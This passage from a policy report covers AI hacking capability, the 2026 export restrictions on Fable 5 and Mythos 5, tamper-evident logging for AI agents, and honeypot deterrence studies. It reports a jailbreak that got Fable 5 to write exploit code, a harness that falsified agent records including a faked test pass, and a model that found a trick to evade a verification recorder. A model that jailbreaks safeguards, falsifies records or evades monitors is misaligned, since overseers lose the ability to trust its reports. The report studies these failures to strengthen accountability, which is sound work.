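Supporters and opponents of restricting large models can both use this result. If a tiny model in a good harness finds everything, attackers can use one to get around the restrictions. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) similarly treats the model, harness and tools as a single unit of risk. But if the same model finds almost nothing without the harness, restrictions still hold back novices who can't get a frontier model, because the harness took months of expert work. Riegler and colleagues reply that the states and organised criminals whom policymakers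 worry about already have such experts, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it.

The more likely explanation is that ordinary software did nearly all the work. The rules and handwritten inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the pipeline had already found the only one credited to the model's own reading. Security researchers have known for years that such software finds simple flaws in small programs, so the experiment is weak evidence that tiny AI models are dangerous.

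One planted target also can't show how the pipeline would do on real software, which is far larger and doesn't come with a list of its flaws. The researchers revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws, so a perfect score was almost inevitable. An early version got 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. They did not try a larger model without the harness, so they can't say whether it would have closed the gap. Crashing a program also falls far short of breaking into a company. Riegler and colleagues accept most of these limits and rely only on the difference between the two set-ups.

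AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for more effective harnesses, provides better evidence that harnesses matter. With an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser, two of them critical. On a separate set of 89 tasks, one frontier model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. But the browser search used 192 processors for a week. At $2 to $3 per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $65,000 to $97,000, which a state or a rich gang could afford but most teenagers could not. Restricting models does nothing about the people who build such harnesses, and current law doesn't clearly cover them either.

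### The precedent of cryptography

Vibe Agent Making bases its claim that restriction hurts defenders on an earlier attempt to contain software. During the Cold War, the United States treated encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a government licence to export it. Officials could enforce this while the main users were armies, diplomats and banks. Enforcement became harder after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and harder still once personal computers could do the calculations.

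In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then companies could export mass-market products fairly easily if they limited the secret key to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made one browser version with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

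The government then offered to let companies export products with longer keys in return for access to those keys. It had already promoted the Clipper chip in 1993, which would have let officials hold copies of the keys. From the end of 1996, it allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The next year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls, letting companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost any country after a technical review.

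The controls did weaken security for the people who obeyed them. Foreign customers of American companies got short keys, and so did some Americans, because a company could save money by making one version for everyone. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered that many web servers and browsers still supported export-grade keys and that attackers could trick them into using one. More than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to this attack, known as FREAK, and breaking a key cost about $100 in rented computing.

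But less of this carries over to AI than Vibe Agent Making supposes. Encryption is mainly a defence, so weakening it helps attackers almost by definition, whereas withholding a model that finds flaws hurts both attackers and defenders. The mathematics behind strong ciphers was public, and a good programmer in any country could implement one in a few pages of code, but nobody can reproduce Mythos Preview from its published description. Officials could not disable a copy of PGP once it had left the country, while a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

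An open-weight model is much more like PGP, since anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it. Restriction still had some effect on encryption. Strong encryption took most of the 1990s to become normal in software sold abroad, and in the meantime American intelligence agencies presumably read some messages that they would otherwise have lost. If the purpose of restriction is to gain time, that could count as a success for the agencies, though not for the people whose messages they read. For AI, the delay seems to be months.

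### The restrictions of 2026

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use those months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, as its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes.

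Anthropic's lead over other closed models was brief. Riegler and colleagues note that by 30 April AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, against three. This weakens the claim that one company can keep a skill to itself, but the chokepoint remains because OpenAI can also log what its users do and refuse them. The main drawback of Glasswing was that organisations outside it had to protect themselves with weaker models while the partners repaired their software.

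On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive reported this to the Treasury Secretary and that, after a 24-hour scramble, the Commerce Department required a licence for providing either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

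The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon's discovery was apparently minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

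Another experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows how a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can seem more effective than it is. They had small models make 225 attempts to extract harmful material from Claude Sonnet 4, and an automated judge counted 40% of the attempts as successes. One of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful material in any of them. The judge had often counted refusals as successes because they followed the requested format. For GPT-4o, the judge put the success rate at 61% and the researcher put it at 46%. Only one person checked the answers and both models are now old, so the exact rates matter little, but an official who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the gap between the two models was much smaller than it was.

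On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The Atlantic Council reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also promised to let officials test important new models before release. It trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

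The order made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, which achieved very little if other models could do the same things. The conditions may prove more useful. Several of them concern detecting and reporting misuse, and Anthropic was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The government could ask for such things because one company controlled the model, so in this case the chokepoint helped to produce accountability. The government could not have made a similar agreement with everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2.

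But the order had considerable drawbacks. Anthropic says it had to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with official testers if it can lead to enforcement, so the episode may even reduce what governments learn in future. The order's legal basis is also shaky. Rasser points out that nobody has settled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export, and one Anthropic customer has sued.

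On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after an American briefing that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

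This secrecy gives people time to replace the vulnerable algorithms, and both companies plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. It is hard to guess how much time, because a mathematical idea is far easier to leak than a huge model, and if two companies could each find weaknesses, a third probably can. In the meantime, outside cryptographers cannot check the work, and most organisations don't know which of their systems to fix first. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause this research, but the companies' statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

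### Where the refused users go

Gomes fears that people whom a monitored service turns away will move to an unmonitored one. How many do so should depend on what else is available to them. Gomes distinguishes restriction that comes with "governed alternatives", such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, from restriction without them.

Anthropic's arrangements are closer to the first kind. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system passes it to the older Opus 4.8, so the user gets some help and stays on a service that keeps logs. Security professionals can also apply to have certain safeguards removed. Applying works less well for people in a hurry, and safeguards on hosted models have blocked incident responders during a real investigation. Someone in that position has a strong reason to download an open-weight model.

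Gomes's closest evidence about people who mean harm is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Department of Justice broke it up. The case shows that determined buyers evade restrictions, but investigators did catch this network, and chip smugglers are not hackers. A count of attackers who left a hosted model because of a restriction would settle the question, but Gomes does not have one.

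Even if many attackers do leave hosted models, the loss may be smaller than it sounds. An attacker who moves from the best hosted model to the best open-weight one gives up several months of progress, which helps defenders whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. Investigators lose a log that would have been useful if the host had noticed the misuse or the police had known where to ask. But hosts can miss a great deal, as they did with the hacker in Uren's example, so investigators may not have had much visibility to lose. The months of delay help, however, only if defenders use them to make repairs.

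### Repairs made in the time gained

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures preserved in Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average rate between those dates, a little over three patches a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody found another flaw.

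That is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them will be false alarms, and other flaws are real but too minor to bother with. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many earlier reports were duplicates, which the company has stopped counting. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that highly. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

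A patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, but a hospital that hasn't installed it is no safer. In the May figures, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws.

There are too few people to review findings and write patches. By November Claude had produced 37,966 possible findings, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Another three months of restriction would help only if somebody paid for more reviewers and maintainers, or if AI took over more of their work. Companies that repair their own code can go much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. We don't know how serious those flaws were, but the figure is some evidence against the view that defenders benefit mainly from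 exclusive access to the best model.

The 629 open-source patches were not all a result of restriction either. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale, more defenders and more attackers would have been searching for flaws. Restriction changed who could search first. The period from 7 April to 2 November was just under seven months, about the longest delay defenders could expect based on AISI's July estimate. At the end of it, roughly seven out of eight reported flaws in open-source software still had no known patch.

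### A temporary chokepoint

The evidence suggests that chokepoints exist but do not last. On 12 June, a letter from one government department led a company to switch off two of the world's most capable models everywhere, and a few companies can still decide who gets access to the newest skills. There was never much of a chokepoint for harnesses, and the one for skills that closed models had in early 2026 has mostly gone. American officials cannot bring it back by giving orders to American companies, because the leading open-weight models come from China.

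The move to accountability rests on the premise that hacking capability cannot be contained, which is partly wrong. A chokepoint that leaks after a few months cannot keep a skill from criminals permanently, but it can give defenders first use of a new model. While it lasts, the host can also keep records that nobody can demand from a stranger with a private copy. So far defenders have used the time rather badly. That is a reason to spend more on repairs, but only a weak reason to give up the delay, since attackers would get new models sooner and the backlog of repairs would remain.

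## Technical designs: records that can prove what an AI system did

A host's log is useful as evidence only if outsiders have reason to trust it. The company that keeps it may want to hide something, and an intruder could edit it. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and most proposals for making AI agents accountable now rely on the tamper-evident logs they developed.

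### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Most systems use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks what agents may do, hashes together the previous hash, a sequence number and the new entry's contents.

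Suppose a security tester's agent is allowed to scan certain machines and logs the number of each machine it scans. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy rule instead of SHA-256. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of (previous hash + machine number)², and the first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Machine scanned | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | (0 + 412)² = 169,744 | 744 |
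| 2 | 87 | (744 + 87)² = 690,561 | 561 |
| 3 | 305 | (561 + 305)² = 749,956 | 956 |

Machine 87 turns out to belong to somebody else, so the tester changes the second entry to machine 88. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 832² = 692,224, which gives a hash of 224, but the log still has 561. If the tester overwrites 561 with 224, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because (224 + 305)² = 279,841 gives 841 instead of 956. The tester has to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end.

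That is easy for someone who controls the log. The new chain ends in 841 and is consistent, so only someone who wrote down 956 beforehand can tell that anything changed. The operator therefore has to keep sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point, that logs kept by their operator may reveal tampering but still require people to trust the operator.

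The toy rule is also too weak. Machine 425 would have given (744 + 425)² = 1,366,561, which also ends in 561, so the tester could have substituted 425 for 87 without changing the rest of the chain. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

Operators usually also sign the hashes with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This makes it hard for an operator to disown a log later, but the operator can still sign a new version. Signatures are more useful against intruders. In a design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, which *NovaFabric* (2026) lists as a predecessor, the machine replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder can't forge entries made before the break-in.

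However, old signatures may not stay reliable. Operators can't yet tell whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect the signatures on their old logs. A dated copy of a log's hash, held by an outsider, would still help verify the log, provided the hash function is sound.

Proving a single entry in a chain is awkward because the proof involves every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The operator gives the root to outsiders. To prove one entry, the operator supplies the entry and the hash it needs to be paired with at each level. The checker uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the root the operator gave out.

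A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds only one more hash. The checker sees none of the other entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to log the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or hacked authority could issue one for a bank's website to a thief. The logs are public, so the bank can look for any certificate in its name that it never ordered. Outsiders can also request proof that today's log still contains yesterday's entries, which makes it hard for the log's operator to remove one unnoticed. According to *Right to History*, the scheme now protects billions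 of certificates.

Certificate logging needed more than hashing to work. The main browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so a thief gains little from an unlogged one. A bank also knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. An attacker's AI agent faces no comparable check, because a vulnerable server will run a malicious command whether or not anyone has logged it.

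### What the record has to contain

A perfectly preserved log may still omit what an investigator needs. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) uses the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm promises that a person approves every external email. Zhao restates this as a checkable claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Three records, each written by a different system, bear on this claim: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

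The records agree for one email. The server logged at 10:02:11 that a named employee had approved sending a particular file to a particular address, and the gateway delivered the same file there four seconds later. The only sign of approval for a second email is a click in the agent's chat window. If the server's log is complete and contains no approval, that email alone disproves the firm's claim. The firm lost the server's log for a third email while moving its storage, so nobody can tell whether anyone approved that email. Zhao argues that calling it a violation would be a mistake.

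A security test would need similar records. They should name the tester responsible for the agent and include the client's permission, with the addresses and dates it covers. They should also list each command, its target and the response. At least one record should come from a system the agent can't write to, such as a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic.

Current systems are far from keeping records that can prove what an AI agent did. An agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, normally writes the log of the agent's actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by that same software, and the other thirteen lacked even that.

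A September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao points out that the minimum fields include the action an agent requested and leave out details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Such a log might show that an agent ran a scan but not whose computers it scanned.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the same month, asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. The paper received more than 600 responses.

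NIST's August post *Back to the Future* describes how people in many organisations meanwhile let agents use their passwords or run under their accounts, so the log doesn't show whether the agent or its owner acted. Agents that ask for permission too often also train people to click "allow" without thinking, and then even a recorded approval is little evidence that the person considered the request.

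In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and should leave a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, was still soliciting comments in November through its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

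Linking an agent's identity to a person matters because one person can run many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. If each identity had covered only the agent, investigators would have had an average of nearly 90 identities for each person they wanted to find.

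The NIST project, though, would do little to identify attackers even if it succeeded completely. Its concept paper concentrates on agents inside businesses and says the first phase will not cover external agents from untrusted sources, a category that includes attackers' agents. That restriction is reasonable for a project meant to help companies use agents safely.

### Integrity, completeness, truth and intent

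A hash chain with an outside copy of its latest hash prevents anyone from changing an old entry unnoticed (**integrity**), but it does not ensure that every action has an entry (**completeness**). People who call a log "tamper-proof" often imply more than the cryptography provides. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a recorder with hash chains, Merkle proofs and outside copies, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

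Zhao proves that no check of the log alone can fill this gap. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, and every hash and signature verifies in both, because the unlogged email has no entry to check. Any method that uses only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, so if it certifies the first, it wrongly certifies the second.

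A separate record can reveal actions missing from the agent's log if every relevant action has to pass through the system that writes that record. In Zhao's example, the agent's log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The gateway's record doesn't establish who sent the fourth, since a person might have been using the account. Showing that the firm kept its promise also requires evidence about every email, whereas a single unauthorised email can show that the firm broke it.

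The third property is **truth**. In an experiment on this property, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out something the model had said, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the records after the harness wrote them.

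Records can also be unintentionally misleading. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action at a time from the model. If the model proposes several at once, the harness rejects the message and records neither the message nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs, and the records looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered records. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people did worse than the first AI reader, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

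A second recorder, placed outside the harness, did far better. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two accounts. In the cleanest test, with all the rules fixed in advance, the software caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about fabricated text on 84 untouched records. The researchers also gave the rules to an AI model and asked it to cheat. The model found one trick, copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, which worked all 35 times. The researchers blocked it with one line of code, and the model's next 50 attempts failed.

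In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed software test to a success before the result reached the model or the record, so the log of the conversation with the model also contained the false result. The recorder still detected the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had separately logged how the test program ended. A good recorder therefore has to log what an agent did as well as the messages between the agent and the model.

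These results are good, but they come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. They also assume that whoever runs the second recorder is honest and that only the harness's records might be false. In a cyberattack, the person running the whole system is the one likely to falsify records. Dai and colleagues address this by using the records kept by the company hosting the model. They retrieved the company's records of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched their recorder's exactly. This check isn't available when an attacker runs a private copy of a model, because no hosting company is keeping records.

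The last property is **intent**. Zhao notes that a recorded approval doesn't show what the approver understood or meant. An agent can log its reasons, but researchers have found that the reasoning a model displays doesn't always match how it reached its answer. An investigator has to infer intent from the circumstances, as courts do with people. For example, a client's signed permission makes an innocent explanation much more likely, and a ransom note makes one much less likely.

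### Who can keep a record in each setting

The value of these designs depends on whether anyone other than the suspect can keep records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy from September, rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, two could be ready in roughly two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The fifteen include all seven methods of control but none of the three methods that would give the strongest cryptographic proof of what a model computed.

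"Deployable" here means that a major provider sells the underlying technology. A deployable method may still fail to stop a determined opponent, so Ansari also rates each method against opponents with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the twenty methods Ansari rates adequate.

| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of somebody else's AI service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
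| Organisation deploying the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Against a state that deploys a model itself, seventeen methods are inadequate and three offer partial coverage. One person assigned the ratings, and a second re-rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed exactly on five, so I would take the pattern more seriously than the exact numbers. The second row is also too optimistic for this report because its evidence comes from large commercial providers. The nine methods that work against a weak deployer might not work against a teenager running a downloaded model at home.

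The provider of a hosted model can link an account to its requests, but how long it keeps that link varies. Ansari found in May that OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with exceptions for approved customers. Google kept them for 90 days in its standard tier and 60 days in a separate tier for some models with advanced hacking capabilities. If a victim discovered a break-in ten weeks later, the default OpenAI log would be gone. Providers also see only part of what happens, since they receive a request to attack a certain machine but no proof of who owns it.

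Two of the providers Ansari studied, Anthropic and Google, also sign some of a model's intermediate reasoning, and Google signs requests to use a tool. Ansari rates this method the most robust of the twenty. The signatures let the provider recognise its own output when a customer sends it back, but a court or victim can't yet use them to verify it independently.

A company that rents out computers for running open-weight models can't normally read the requests, but it has the customer's account and payment details and can record when a machine was in use and which addresses it contacted. These records could be enough to connect a customer with an attack if the victim knows where the attack came from and the customer gave a real name. Even these records are hard to assemble when a service splits the work among computers belonging to many strangers.

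When an AI system runs on a private computer, the user may control all records of its activity there. Ansari, who writes that this setting has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", relies instead on control of the hardware. The victim's logs and those of any network the attack passed through remain, but they describe the intrusion and may not show that an AI was involved.

### Chips that report what they are running

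Hardware attestation is meant to let an outside party verify what software a private computer has loaded without trusting its owner. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded. A checker then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The checker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the hash with those of known programs. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

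Much of this technology exists. Google sells cloud machines that can attest to the software they run, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support similar protection. But none of the four providers in Ansari's study offered attestation through its AI service, and Ansari thinks adding it would take two to three years. Certifying each of a model's answers would require longer research. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the question, still require far too much computation for the largest models.

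Even a perfect attestation shows only which software is running, not what it is being used for. The same model in the same harness produces the same hash whether it is testing a hospital's network or attacking it. These protected environments can also hinder investigators, because the company that owns the machine cannot see inside them. An attacker who rented one could prove that it was running an approved model while hiding every instruction.

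Gomes wants to go further, with chips that log training runs and limit how much computing they will do for software that has not proved its identity. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is one such proposal. A limit built into the chip could affect someone with a private copy of a model, which ordinary logging cannot do. But this approach again relies on restriction, this time at the chip. Someone would also have to decide which software to approve, and hackers and governments would be tempted to target that authority.

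Existing hardware is the most serious obstacle, and Gomes acknowledges this transition problem. If every new chip from 2028 had an attestation system that could not be removed, chips bought in 2027 would still work without reporting to anyone. These older chips would go out of use only slowly, and they could run better models every year because, as Toner argues, any fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper to run. A rule for new chips could eventually cover large data centres, where owners replace equipment and inspectors can visit, but it would miss a great deal of hacking capability elsewhere.

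### If only honest people keep logs

Attackers have no reason to keep such logs. Vibe Agent Making responds that if honest agents can prove what they are, the rest will stand out. This is partly right, and a simple calculation shows how much it depends on how many honest users take part.

Suppose 10,000 automated sessions examine a company's systems each month, and 100 of them (1%) are hostile. The rest come from search engines, researchers, customers' agents and the company's own testers. If 90% of the honest sessions carry a verified identity, 990 honest sessions remain unverified alongside the 100 hostile ones, so about 9% of unverified sessions are hostile. If 99% are verified, only 99 honest sessions remain unverified, and about half of the unverified sessions are hostile. Verifying identity therefore works well for singling out hostile sessions only when nearly all honest operators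 take part.

It also assumes that attackers stay in the unverified group. If 20 of the 100 use stolen credentials, that group becomes slightly less suspicious, and the company may let those 20 through because they look legitimate. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They matter for accountability partly because of this danger. Attackers could also register a company to obtain a genuine identity, or trick a verified agent into doing the work for them.

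The reply is strongest inside an organisation. A hospital can require every agent on its internal network to identify itself and disconnect any that doesn't, so it can get close to full participation. On a public website it has to serve strangers, and NIST warns that businesses may struggle even to tell an agent from a human customer. Even on the internal network, the requirement works because the hospital refuses unidentified agents, which is access control. A defender who finds that a session is probably hostile can block it, but still doesn't know whom to punish.

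### What universal logging would cost in privacy

A universal logging system would have to record a very large number of innocent people to catch a few attackers. If a service has 10 million customers and 1,000 of them are attackers, it keeps the records of 9,999 innocent people for each attacker. If half of the attackers move to private models, that figure doubles to about 20,000, while the innocent customers lose just as much privacy. Intrusive logging could also drive some innocent customers to unmonitored tools, as Gomes fears restriction will.

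Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that nobody has settled how much of it existing privacy law allows. The requests may contain medical letters, unpublished source code or a company's plans. The second recorder that Dai and colleagues tested also has to store a lot of data. On one set of runs, its log had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it was checking, and in practice was 2.78 times their size.

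A large store of logs is also worth stealing. On Moltbook, a badly configured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses and agents' private messages. NIST notes that people often leave passwords and tokens unprotected in log files. Security testers' logs could be even more dangerous, because attackers could use any flaws recorded there that the client has not yet fixed.

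Some of this exposure is avoidable. An operator can publish the root of a Merkle tree without publishing any entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and can disclose one event at a time. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies and the outcome of each decision remains. However, a hash can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. Anyone with a list of a firm's employee email addresses could hash each one and look for a match, unless the system had added a secret random value before hashing.

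Zhao recommends that the second recorder keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim, and that operators limit who can see them and for how long. This is sensible when the firm knows the claim in advance, as with approval for emails. It suits criminal investigations less well, because the police rarely know in advance which details they will need, and deleting data to protect innocent customers may also remove evidence.

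A narrower rule could require full logs only from agents that test or attack computer systems. It would affect far fewer people, many of them professionals who already keep records for their clients. But a host can't tell which customers are doing this work without examining their requests. It could use software to screen every request and store only those that appear to concern hacking, which would leave less data to steal but would still screen everyone.

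## Experiments and field studies: whether the risk of being caught deters attackers

Even a perfect log deters only people who expect somebody to use it against them. Criminologists have tested this by setting up decoy computers, known as honeypots, and showing a warning to some of the people who broke in.

### Warnings on decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two such experiments at a large American university. The decoys rejected a set number of password guesses, then let the intruder in. Some displayed a long banner saying that unauthorised use could lead to criminal penalties, that the owner monitored the system, and that evidence might go to the police. The first experiment recorded about 1,000 intrusions on 86 machines, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 machines.

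Intruders who saw the warning banner were no more likely to leave at once and came back just as often, but they stayed for less time. START, a University of Maryland research consortium that helped fund the work, reports in *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* that the banner raised the probability of a session ending sooner by more than 20%. Maimon argued that shorter sessions matter because a hacker can do much less damage in five minutes than in ten.

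CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime-prevention programmes, reviewed the first of these experiments and two later ones and rated warning banners "Ineffective". The two verdicts can be reconciled using criminologists' distinction between absolute deterrence, where people don't commit the crime, and restrictive deterrence, where they commit it but change how they do it to reduce the risk. The banner produced a little restrictive deterrence and apparently no absolute deterrence. It also appeared late, only after the intruder had broken in.

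Wilson, Maimon and two colleagues then tried a shorter message: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." They put it on 324 of 660 compromised machines. Machines with the banner averaged 4.48 intrusions, compared with 4.44 for machines without it. START's summary, *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), focuses on behaviour during some of those intrusions. Intruders who stayed for at least 50 seconds were 8% less likely to type any commands if they had seen the banner. On machines where nobody had typed anything during the first visit, intruders typed commands during the second visit in 38% of cases with the banner and 47% without.

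The difference is real but fragile. Random assignment makes the two sets of machines comparable at the start, but the banner may then have influenced which intruders stayed for 50 seconds and which typed nothing. Comparing only those intruders therefore loses some of randomisation's protection against bias. Across all first visits, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands.

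Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, studied the commands intruders entered once inside, such as those for moving between folders or changing who could open a file. Their 502 machines appear to be the ones from Maimon's second experiment, so this is probably not a fully independent test. The long banner made no significant difference overall. It reduced these commands among intruders who had broken into ordinary accounts, but not among those with administrator rights, who could do the most harm and accounted for 415 of the 553 intrusions.

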